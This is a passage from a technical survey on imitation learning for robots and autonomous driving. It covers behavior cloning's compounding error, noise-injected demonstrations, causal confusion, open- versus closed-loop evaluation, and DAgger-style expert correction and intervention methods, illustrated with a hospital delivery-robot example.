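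To test this, they trained policies on demonstrations from people and from artificial experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could currently observe. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best on all four simulated tasks when they executed several actions between observations, while those trained on the memoryless experts did best when they observed after every action. In a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and hidden plans to the memoryless expert restored the advantage of longer action sequences.

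They then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, the policy still did best with four actions at a time, as one would expect from the theory of compounding error. With 200 or more, that advantage largely disappeared. Three rounds of expert corrections, 40 per round, barely changed which length worked best.

Giving the policy more memory had a larger effect. Real robots had to tip a single pill out of a bottle in one task and slide a slip of paper into a tight bag in the other. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

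| Frames the policy sees | Pill, 2 actions between looks | Pill, 8 actions | Paper slip, 2 actions | Paper slip, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |

With 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval around the 90% result runs from 70% to 97%, so single comparisons are uncertain. But both tasks and the simulations show the same reversal. The tool-hanging result is harder to explain by memory, because its expert was designed to be memoryless. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the cause was a small training set, or that the expert's behavior appeared to depend on memory because the expert often failed and only its successful runs were kept.

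Compounding error thus seems to matter most when demonstrations are scarce. Chunking is also an awkward remedy for a delivery robot, because at a meter per step, the robot would travel eight meters down the corridor during an eight-action sequence without checking whether someone had stepped into its path. A policy with a longer memory that takes a new observation at every step is safer when there is enough data to train it.

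### Adding noise while the expert steers

Another remedy is to change how the demonstrations are recorded. The porter steers as usual while a device adds small random nudges to the commands, so the robot strays and the porter has to bring it back. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) chooses nudges that resemble the errors the trained policy is likely to make. It records a batch of noisy demonstrations, trains a policy on them and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's. The noise in the next batch follows the pattern of those differences, scaled to a guess of the size of the final policy's errors.

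Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done. On a simulated humanoid, the noise DART added to the expert's actions reduced the expert's reward by 5% during training, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. Four people also trained a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, and DART performed 62% better than plain cloning on average. They note that noise doesn't help if the robot can represent the expert's behavior perfectly and has enough data. Their theory also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert controls the robot, which may not hold for people.

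*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that the noise added to the expert's commands need not be modeled on the clone's errors. Its guarantee covers robots that are unstable by themselves, provided that the expert keeps them stable and that the expert, the clone and the robot's response are all smooth. The noise must stay below a limit set by that smoothness, half the runs must be free of noise, and the recordings must contain the expert's intended commands, without the noise. The total squared deviation is then at most a constant times (T/σ²) × (squared error on the recordings), where T is the length of the run and σ is the size of the noise. This bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially, and larger noise improves it, up to the limit.

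The clean runs are necessary because random nudges in many dimensions are almost never close to zero. Noisy runs can therefore surround the expert's path without touching it, and a policy can match the expert on all of them but still be wrong on the path itself. The system magnifies nudges in the same directions in which it magnifies errors, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the clone's errors would grow most, and the nudges don't have to explore every direction equally.

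In HalfCheetah runs of 300 steps, adding enough noise to the demonstrator's commands made cloning much better, about as good as DAgger and DART. All three methods used the same total number of runs, but DAgger and DART collected theirs over five rounds, retraining after each. The plain-noise method collected all its data at once and never ran a partly trained policy. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones ruined the result at the largest noise level. On the harder Humanoid task, plain noise reliably improved the clone. DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed badly, and DART sometimes did worse because it concentrated its noise too aggressively.

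### Calibrating noise without a noisy robot

Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, avoid making the expert control a noisy robot. They compare the policy's predicted actions with recorded ones and run mixtures of the two in a simulator to estimate how far the policy would stray. They then shift the recorded states by about that much and use a simple controller to generate actions that lead back to the expert's path. The method requires calculating a sensible return path, which is easy when actions are joint positions but may not be for other robots.

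They tested it in simulation with a motion planner as the expert. When a flat, three-jointed arm had to reach through clutter, cloning from the original demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. Adding five rounds of corrections, in which the expert took over when the arm got into trouble, raised this to 87.3%. Adding calibrated noise around the same corrections raised it to 89.3%, and across all rounds the noise improved success by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Calibrated noise matched the best fixed noise level, which they could find only by trying several. In a more realistic 3D task, noise raised success from 57.4% to 68.8% after one round and from 58.1% to 63.4% after two, but these are averages of only three repetitions, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points.

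The best noise level fell as the policy improved. This is more consistent with DART's approach of matching noise to the policy's errors than with the advice to use as much noise as smoothness allows. The task may explain the conflict with that advice, since a large shift in a narrow passage can put the arm somewhere the expert would never be. The labels may also explain it, because Wang and Kantor generated the corrections with a controller instead of recording them from an expert.

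### The risk of the noise itself

Noise added during a real demonstration pushes the robot off course, and the 5% loss of reward under DART is an average, so it can include rare disasters. In the Humanoid experiments with plain noise, the simulated robot fell so often at the highest noise level that the experiment recorded only 80% of the planned steps. Such falls would be unacceptable near a hospital stairwell. The researchers had chosen that noise level as an upper limit because of the falls.

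According to the stability formula, if no nudge moves the robot more than σ, the robot always stays within Cσ/(1 − ρ) of where the porter would have taken it without noise. Suppose the porter's corrections shrink any deviation by a factor of 0.9 per step, with C = 1. Nudges of up to 10 centimeters can then add up to at most one meter. If the lanes are a meter wide, the edge of the stairwell is 2.5 meters from the middle of the left lane, so the robot can't reach it. This guarantee holds only if the porter keeps correcting and the noise has a strict maximum. The Gaussian noise used in DART has no maximum, and nobody knows a human porter's C and ρ exactly.

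The same limit restricts what the robot can learn from the recordings. Random nudges mostly cancel out, so the robot would usually stay within about 30 centimeters of the porter's path. It could enter the right lane, which starts 1.5 meters away, only with nudges of more than 15 centimeters. With nudges of 25 centimeters, the formula no longer rules out the robot going over the edge. The hospital could switch the noise off between meters 40 and 60, but the recordings would then contain no corrections in the stretch where a mistake would do the most harm.

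## What has imitation of human drivers shown?

Recordings of good driving, like recordings of a good porter, contain few examples of correcting a mistake. Adding noise to the steering would produce more, but doing so on a public road would be dangerous. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University faced this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. Pomerleau reports in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could learn to steer from a human driver's example in under five minutes.

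Pomerleau supplied the missing corrections by altering the camera images instead of the driving. Software shifted each image to show the road as it would look if the van had strayed, and paired the new image with a steering angle that would bring the van back.

Shifted images add positions missing from the training data, but they don't add missing events. A four-minute training run contained few passing cars, if any, and the network could drive erratically when one appeared. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, added artificial examples of such rare scenes. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour. Both methods require someone to know in advance what the training data lacks.

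### Sixty days of human driving

A much larger set of recordings might make such additions unnecessary. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested this at the self-driving company Waymo with about 30 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. A separate system gave their network a map drawn from above, with other vehicles as boxes, so the network didn't have to interpret camera images. From this map, it predicted the driver's path over the next two seconds.

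In simulation, plain cloning handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. But the car never recovered in any of the 20 tests that started it off-center or at an angle on a curve. When a parked car narrowed the road, the simulated car hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

Bansal and colleagues then altered some of the recorded drives. They moved the midpoint of a drive by up to half a meter along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path from the driver's starting point through the new midpoint to the original end point. They also penalized the network during training if its predicted position overlapped another vehicle or left the road.

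The penalties depend on the altered drives. The human drivers never crashed, so a network that predicts them closely never predicts a crash, and the penalties stay near zero. Some of the altered paths run into other cars or off the road, so the penalties have something to correct.

Even so, with both the altered drives and the penalties, the car recovered in only half the tests on the curve, no more than with the altered drives alone. It recovered every time only after the team also reduced the weight on imitation. For their preferred version, they ignored how well the network matched the driver's movements in a random half of the training examples. Collisions with the parked car fell to 10%, though some of those may have been unavoidable because the car started too fast. The same version did worse behind a slow car, twice trying to squeeze past and grazing the edge of the road. It also drove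 a real car, but the team judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

### When the brake light is the best clue

ChauffeurNet's inputs included the car's recent path, and Bansal and colleagues hid that path in half the training examples. This kept the network from relying on the shortcut Spencer and colleagues describe, in which a car brakes because it was already braking.

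de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this kind of mistake, in which a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. They illustrate it with a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone can learn to brake because the light is on instead of because a pedestrian is crossing.

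As a hypothetical example of how well this shortcut can score, suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on differs from the driver's braking on two frames out of 600, so it is 99.7% accurate. On the road it never brakes, because the light stays off until the policy brakes.

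More recordings don't change that percentage, since the shortcut fails on only two of the 600 frames in each extra minute. In principle those two frames are enough to rule it out, because a policy that responds to the pedestrian gets all 600 right. But the camera may not show what the driver reacted to. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models the hazard in this example as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the clone can't see the hazard, the light is the best predictor of what the driver will do next, and a larger dataset only strengthens the network's reliance on it.

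The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Pong by showing the expert's previous action as a number on the screen. The clone that saw the number was better than the clone that didn't at predicting expert actions held back from training, but it played worse. They also cite other researchers' experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that could see the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that couldn't, but it covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a lot.

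Their remedy was to train one network with inputs that they could switch on and off, and then search for the combination that the expert's actions depend on. Each combination gives a candidate policy, and they compared the candidates either by running them and measuring total reward, or by asking the expert about states where they disagreed. Running them worked better. It found the right inputs within tens of runs on two simple control tasks and undid the damage in Pong and one other Atari game, where asking the expert hadn't helped. Hiding inputs at random, as ChauffeurNet does with the past path, was less effective. They did not test the remedy on driving, where running the candidates would mean trying out policies that ignore pedestrians, so the search would have to be done in a simulator. *GABRIL* (2025) avoids such trials by using data on where people look to guide what the network learns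 from each image.

### Cars that stop and don't start again

A car waiting at a red light stays still in nearly every recorded frame. A model trained to imitate these recordings can learn that a stationary car should remain stationary, and then fail to move when the light turns green. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A robotaxi that stalls this way can block a road.

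The study used CARLA, a driving simulator, and up to 100 hours of demonstrations from a scripted driver that had exact information about the map and all other traffic. The demonstrations already included steering noise and the driver's corrections for it. A test drive succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a collision.

More data made the inertia problem worse. In an empty town and weather that were not in the training data, a clone trained on 10 hours of data succeeded on 91% of drives, while one trained on 100 hours succeeded on 55%. The share of drives that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. The extra data reduced the share of traffic lights that the car crossed on red from 47% to 27% in the training town, but increased it from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

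Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to the makeup of the data. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, and a larger dataset can repeat these many more times without adding much variety. Random variation in training also matters, especially in dense traffic, where retraining the same network from a different random start could change its success rate by tens of percentage points. However, failures from standing still rose with the amount of data even across repeated training runs.

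To counter the problem, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encouraged it to use visible clues, such as free space ahead, instead of the measured speed. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still stopped and never restarted.

### Adding a penalty for collisions

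Waymo revisited the limits of imitation with a larger dataset in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To sort the segments by difficulty, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's existing planners would crash or nearly crash on each segment in simulation.

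They combined cloning with reinforcement learning in a simulator built from the recordings. The policy maximizes

expected total reward + λ × (average log-probability of the recorded actions),

where λ sets the weight on imitation. The reward contains only penalties, which begin when the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or the road edge. In familiar situations the policy can follow the human drivers, and where there are few examples the reward has more influence.

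The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road after training on the most difficult tenth of the segments, and how far it got along the route compared with the human driver. The method in the third row also imitates the driver, but it practices in the simulator and tries to match the states the driver visits as well as the driver's actions.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full mix | Progress, full mix |
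|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, adding the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better of the two imitation methods, and by 55% compared with plain cloning. This is good evidence that a simple penalty helps where examples are scarce. But on the full mix of segments, imitation with practice in simulation failed slightly less often than the combined method and drove farther. The combined method's advantage on hard segments may come partly from driving more slowly. In a further test, adding a small reward for progress made the car travel noticeably farther with little loss of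 safety.

The simulator also distorts the comparison because other vehicles replay their recorded movements and can't react, so they may drive into a car that has slowed down or changed its path. Among 40 sampled failures per method, Lu and colleagues found 15 such crashes for the combined method and 6 for imitation with practice. Even allowing for these crashes, none of the policies is close to safe. A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second segment means about one failure every six minutes.

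### Predicting well and driving badly

Lu and colleagues measured failures in **closed-loop** evaluation, where the policy's actions move the car and its next input depends on where the car ends up. Many published driving scores come from an easier test, **open-loop** evaluation, where the policy predicts what the driver did next in a recorded situation and the recording continues unchanged regardless of the prediction.

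A policy that predicts recorded drives more accurately can be worse at driving. ChauffeurNet's plain clone predicted recorded drives more accurately than the final version, which drove far better. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern across a range of planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. Scores run from 0 to 100, and in the closed-loop test shown here the other vehicles react to the car.

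| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, ignores other traffic | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own state as input | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Hand-written rule for following traffic | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, with a short simulation of each option | 42 | 92 |
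| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned long-range predictions | 84 | 92 |

The best predictor of human driving among these, PDM-Open, uses only the car's own motion and the middle of the lane it should follow. That is usually enough to guess where a human will go, even without information about other vehicles. IDM, a rule more than twenty years old, predicts humans badly but drives better than any of the purely learned planners. In one example, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, while PDM-Open chose the human's lane and then veered off the road as its errors accumulated.

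PDM-Open also showed signs of causal confusion. In a version without the lane information, adding the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score from 51 to 38.

The mismatch has causes besides distribution shift. The open-loop score is based on a prediction eight seconds ahead, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of the plan. PDM-Hybrid therefore changes PDM-Closed's plan only after the first two seconds, which doubles the open-loop score without changing how the car drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests often penalize reasonable alternatives to what the driver did, while closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and the simulator. For example, nuPlan gives every planner a perfect view of its surroundings, which suits hand-written rules.

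*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that most entries to a public nuPlan competition also scored well in the open-loop test but much worse in closed loop. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls low error on held-back recordings necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. IDM's results suggest that low error isn't strictly necessary. Statistical methods can estimate a new policy's performance from logs more carefully than a prediction score does, but they need data on the actions the new policy would take.

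### Ninety-degree turns in 2026

Newer driving models still show this gap in a maneuver as ordinary as a turn. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 269 turns in three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. These simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings and render what the camera would see wherever the car goes. The paper compared the results with scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that evaluates a four-second plan starting from a recorded moment.

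| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Adapted openpilot | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The first four models had passed 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM under a stricter rule. The car failed most often by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles.

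Gao and colleagues traced many of these failures to small errors in the car's heading. When they placed garage at the human driver's recorded positions inside a junction, its plan strayed more than a meter from the human's path on 2–3% of frames, compared with 12% when garage drove itself. When they rotated the car four degrees at the entrance to a junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed. Moving the car five centimeters sideways had almost no effect. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error fixed about half of the failed turns they tried, while corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed almost none.

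The last model in the table began as openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that could keep a car in its lane but wasn't designed for such turns. The team retrained 5% of its parameters, first on driving logs and then with DAgger in AlpaSim, where a program with access to the map supplied the right path from wherever the car had ended up. Success on AlpaSim's turns rose from 19% to 51% after training on the logs and to 76% after DAgger. It also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, where the model had never practiced. Without the examples from the model's own driving, success was 9 to 15 percentage points lower.

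The comparison between models is less clear. The adapted openpilot and garage led in AlpaSim, partly because both trained there, but they did worse than WA-JEPA and DrivoR on HUGSIM.

Gao and colleagues also tried ALVINN's approach of adding artificial deviations to the training data, along with the way back from each. The retrained model recovered from 23 of 27 imposed deviations, compared with 14 for a model trained for just as long without the new data. But it did no better on the turns it drove by itself, which suggests that the artificial deviations differed in some important way from the model's own mistakes.

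*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the same laboratory, counts whole drives instead of turns. The original openpilot scored zero on 247 of 433 AlpaSim scenes, usually because it left the road or its route. Training only on human logs, with route directions as a new input, reduced this to 91, and practice in the simulator brought it down to about 35. However, the model relies on a hand-written rule to keep its distance from the car in front. Without that rule, zero scores rose to 103, about three-quarters of them from front collisions. Gao and colleagues had also used these scenes during development, so the figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

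### Which systems still rely on imitation alone

Most research models still learn mainly from recorded drives, but fewer now learn only by copying the drivers. DrivoR also learns from rule-based scores of possible paths, and AutoVLA uses similar scores as rewards. Both still train on recorded states, so neither is trained to recover from its own mistakes.

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a group of models built around language models, including GPT-Driver, EMMA, DriveVLM, ORION and SimLingo, as based on imitation, which it calls insufficient for closed-loop planning. *PerlAD* (2026) likewise finds that most mainstream methods rely heavily on imitation. Its own method, which uses reinforcement learning in a simulation generated from data, achieved the best closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists problems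 with such training, including badly designed rewards, risky exploration and differences between simulation and the real road.

These are research models, and commercial robotaxis may be trained differently. The two Waymo studies report the company's own experiments. In both, the policy that handled difficult situations best had learned from penalties as well as from human drivers.

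## When do expert corrections help, and how can they be collected safely?

DAgger, the method that improved the adapted openpilot's turns, is short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues designed it to work in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would take there.
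4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the end, a validation test picks the best of the policies.

In the hospital corridor, the first policy might veer into the middle lane at meter 42 and stay there. The porter labels those states "veer left", so the next policy has examples of how to get back. In the early rounds, the robot can pick at random, at each step, whether to carry out the learner's action or the expert's. This keeps a poor first policy from filling the data with states that a better one would never visit.

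Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a human expert's steering. The track floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. More laps of expert driving didn't help a policy trained only on those laps, because they were all much alike. After 15 rounds, with about one lap of new data in each, DAgger's policy never fell off. With an earlier method by the same group, which switches at random between several policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

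### What DAgger guarantees

Each new policy is the best fit to all the states collected so far. For suitable loss functions, this keeps the policies' average error low, even though each policy's error counts only the states that policy reached. The average approaches ε_N, the error that the best single policy would make on all the collected states. At least one policy must do as well as the average, and for that policy

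J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μHε_N + a constant.

As before, J is average total cost and μ is the recoverability parameter. The theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to μH. With only a few runs per round, that number grows with μ²H².

DAgger makes the error rate in this bound measurable, because the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. But it doesn't make mistakes easier to recover from. In the corridor with the ridge, a robot that leaves the left lane can't get back in, so the porter's advice on driving outside that lane is of little use. Here μ equals H, so the bound grows with H² again.

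DAgger also gives up the main safety advantage of learning from recordings. The robot has to reach a bad state before the porter can label it, and the early policies, which are trained on the least data, do much of the driving. Suppose an early policy puts a wheel over the edge of the stairwell once in 50 runs, and each round takes 20 runs. If the policies didn't improve, ten rounds would cause about four such incidents, even if the porter labeled every one correctly. Having the porter label video afterwards doesn't prevent these incidents, because they happen while the video is being recorded. Running the policies in a simulator does prevent them, provided that the simulator is accurate and an expert is available to label the states it produces.

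### When the expert's hand slips

Live questions carry this risk, and Foster and colleagues showed that they don't always help when the recordings are clean and the learner can represent the expert's policy. The case for asking is much stronger when either condition fails.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* considers an expert who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise makes a random slip. The learner has to match what the expert intended. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows like (1/(1 − η))^H, where H is the number of steps, even if the learner knows exactly how often the expert slips and in what way. If the porter slips on 1% of steps, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

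To see where the factor comes from, suppose that every slip sends the robot down a side corridor for the rest of the run. Then only about one run in 23,000 reaches the last meter of the main corridor. If the robot has to make an unusual turn there, the learner may need tens of thousands of recordings to include one example of that turn.

A learner that can ask questions does the driving itself, without the porter's slips. Once it has learned the way to the last meter, it can go there and ask, and the porter's answer is right 99 times out of 100. Repeating the question on other runs exposes the occasional wrong answer. If the noise is known and a run's total reward is at most 1, coming within s of the intended performance takes on the order of

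H² log|Π| / (s²(1 − η)²)

rounds. This grows with the square of the horizon, which is far slower than exponential growth.

The horizon disappears from the bound if the intended policy is deterministic, even when the learner doesn't know the noise. The number of rounds is then on the order of

log|Π| / (s(1 − η(1 + ρ))²),

where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The right answer comes up at least 1 − η of the time, and no wrong answer comes up more than ηρ of the time. The difference between the two is the 1 − η(1 + ρ) in the formula, and it has to be positive for the right answer to stand out. With η = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5 the difference is 0.7, so the learner needs about twice as many rounds as it would with a perfect expert.

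The paper tests this on two tasks. In the first, a model adds 31 numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 7, while noise corrupts the expert's actions with probability 0.2. If the noise affects each of 31 steps independently, only about one recorded run in a thousand is free of it. The second task uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The expert is a language model, made noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to 4. The new method, NAIL, has the learner work through problems as it will in use and compares its steps with the noisy expert's. NAIL did about as well as cloning and the usual method of online questioning when there was little noise, and clearly better than both when there was a lot.

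These results assume that the expert is as reliable when answering questions as when doing the task. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people often aren't, partly because they may never see their commands take effect. If a coin toss keeps moving control back and forth, the steering also seems to lag, and people tend to overcorrect. In the paper's driving simulation, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human's commands took effect on only about half the steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels had become worse. If so, asking a person live can add noise to the answers, and in theory such noise is what makes asking worthwhile.

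### When the learner can't copy the expert

The theorems above also assume that the learner could copy the expert perfectly with enough data. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners that can't, a situation they consider common in practice. For example, a self-driving car may not recognize the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot's body differs from a human's.

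The hospital robot without a microphone is in this position because it can't tell when the porter has heard footsteps on the stairs. Asking the porter what to do helps it no more than recordings do, because the porter will sometimes say "stop" and sometimes "go straight" in situations that look the same to the robot. The robot will sometimes be wrong whatever it does, so it needs to know which mistake is worse, and the porter's labels don't include that.

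Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that such a learner has to interact with the environment to find out which of its mistakes have serious consequences. Their method alternates between searching for a reward function that scores the expert as far above the learner as possible and using reinforcement learning to raise the learner's score on it. To save time, the learner can start practicing from states in the expert's recordings instead of from the beginning of the task.

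That shortcut can backfire when the learner is less able than the expert. A humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to also start the learner from states that the best policy within its abilities would visit. These states might come from clumsier demonstrations or old robot data. The learner still has to practice, which the researchers acknowledge raises safety concerns, so the hospital robot would need to practice in a simulator that includes people on the stairs.

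Questioning the expert can still help if the expert's policy is complicated but its purpose is simple. Suppose the porter crosses a wide lobby by a different route each time, out of habit, and all the routes are equally good. A small network may be unable to reproduce the habit, but it might still represent how much reward to expect from each action if the porter drives from then on. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that being able to represent these expected rewards is enough for a learner that can question the expert during its own runs. Their method, OVI, learns the rule for the first step, fixes it, runs it to see which states come next, and then learns the rule for the second step.

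They also prove that recordings alone can't match this. Without stronger assumptions, the data an offline method needs grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, the expert's network was 64 units wide, and the learners had 10 expert runs or 10 rounds of questions. OVI outscored both cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

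OVI's bound on the number of questions is far too loose to use for planning. When a run's total reward is at most 1, the bound is proportional to H⁵/s⁴, where H is the number of steps and s is the permitted shortfall. For 100 steps and a shortfall of 0.01, that comes to 10¹⁸ before counting the other factors.

### Who decides when to take over

In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), a person watches the learner drive and decides when to take over. If the learner gets into trouble, the person takes full control until the robot is safe again, and only this stretch becomes new training data. Such a takeover is called an **intervention**. It gives better labels than when the person's steering doesn't affect the robot, and it can also prevent an accident. But DAgger's guarantee assumes a label for every state the learner visits, so it doesn't automatically apply to HG-DAgger.

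Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 meters. Every method started with the same cloned policy, which had been trained on 10,000 labeled examples, and then trained it for five more rounds of about 2,000 examples each. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning, with fewer collisions and departures from the road. They also trained on a real car, but the obstacles were simulated, and a separate safety driver watched the car at all times.

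The researchers say their method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognize and respond to danger. At one meter per second, three wrong veers take the delivery robot from the left lane over the edge, and the third comes two seconds after the first. A porter who has watched an hour of uneventful deliveries could easily miss that.

Other methods let the robot call for help, and *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) describes several. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the learner's action will differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger does the same but avoids rapid switching by returning control to the learner only when the predicted difference is well below the level that triggered the takeover. EnsembleDAgger trains several networks on the same data and hands over to the expert when they disagree. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) hands over when a state is unfamiliar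 or failure seems likely, and sets its thresholds to keep the person's help within a chosen limit.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | What has to be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | A person sees trouble | The person watches all the time and reacts quickly |
| SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger | A model predicts a large difference from the expert | The model is right about states it has rarely seen |
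| EnsembleDAgger | Several networks disagree | The networks don't share the same mistake |
| ThriftyDAgger | The state is unfamiliar or failure seems likely | The data contain enough failures to learn from, and help arrives in time |
| TubeDAgger | The robot leaves the region where the expert would be at that moment | The expert's runs keep to a similar schedule |

A robot that calls for help doesn't need constant supervision, but it does need someone to respond. A robot arm can usually stop and wait, but a car at highway speed can't, and a driver who was reading a message needs time to understand the road before steering. Disagreement between networks also doesn't reveal every danger. If five networks all learn to brake only when the dashboard light comes on, they will agree not to brake for a pedestrian while the light is off.

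Before training, TubeDAgger uses expert runs to calculate a "reach-tube", a region for each moment that should contain the expert's state. It uses this tube, rather than a learned model of doubt, to decide when the expert takes over. The learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside the tube. In the corridor, the tube would follow the left lane past the stairwell, and veering into the middle lane would trigger a takeover with one lane to spare.

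Lemmel and colleagues tested TubeDAgger only in simulation, with a program as the expert, so human reaction time was not a factor. On HalfCheetah, control changed hands an average of 84 times before the learner could do the task alone, compared with 536 times for LazyDAgger and 109 for EnsembleDAgger. A second table in the paper gives quite different counts, though TubeDAgger still has the fewest. TubeDAgger saved expert time, but its final policy earned about 10% less reward on HalfCheetah than LazyDAgger's. Its tubes also used a confidence level of only 80%. Fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean safer training, since a tube that is too wide will also produce few.

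For tasks that involve contact, an unexpected force can trigger a request for expert correction. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, trained a robot to plug in USB and power connectors. The policy predicts the force on the robot's hand as well as its motion. Fifty times a second, a detector compares the predicted force with the measured force. If the gap is too large, the robot pauses until a person demonstrates the rest of the insertion, so one person can supervise several robots. Combined with a second network that learns to adjust the original policy's movements, this method raised average success by more than 37% over the methods they compared it with. The detector reacts only after an unexpected force occurs, which is acceptable when a plug meets the edge of a socket. A wheel that has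 lost contact with the floor beside a stairwell would also produce an unexpected force, but too late for a person to prevent the fall.

### What late takeovers teach

A person can take over in time to prevent an accident but too late for the robot to learn much from the correction. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the person takes over just before the robot would crash, it learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

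An experiment on a simulated humanoid measured the effect of slow takeovers, using a program in place of the person to control the delay. With the same amount of expert data, HG-DAgger reached a reward of 4,165 when takeovers were prompt, 3,714 when they were slower and 3,343 when they were slowest. Runs ended early about three times as often with the slowest takeovers as with prompt ones.

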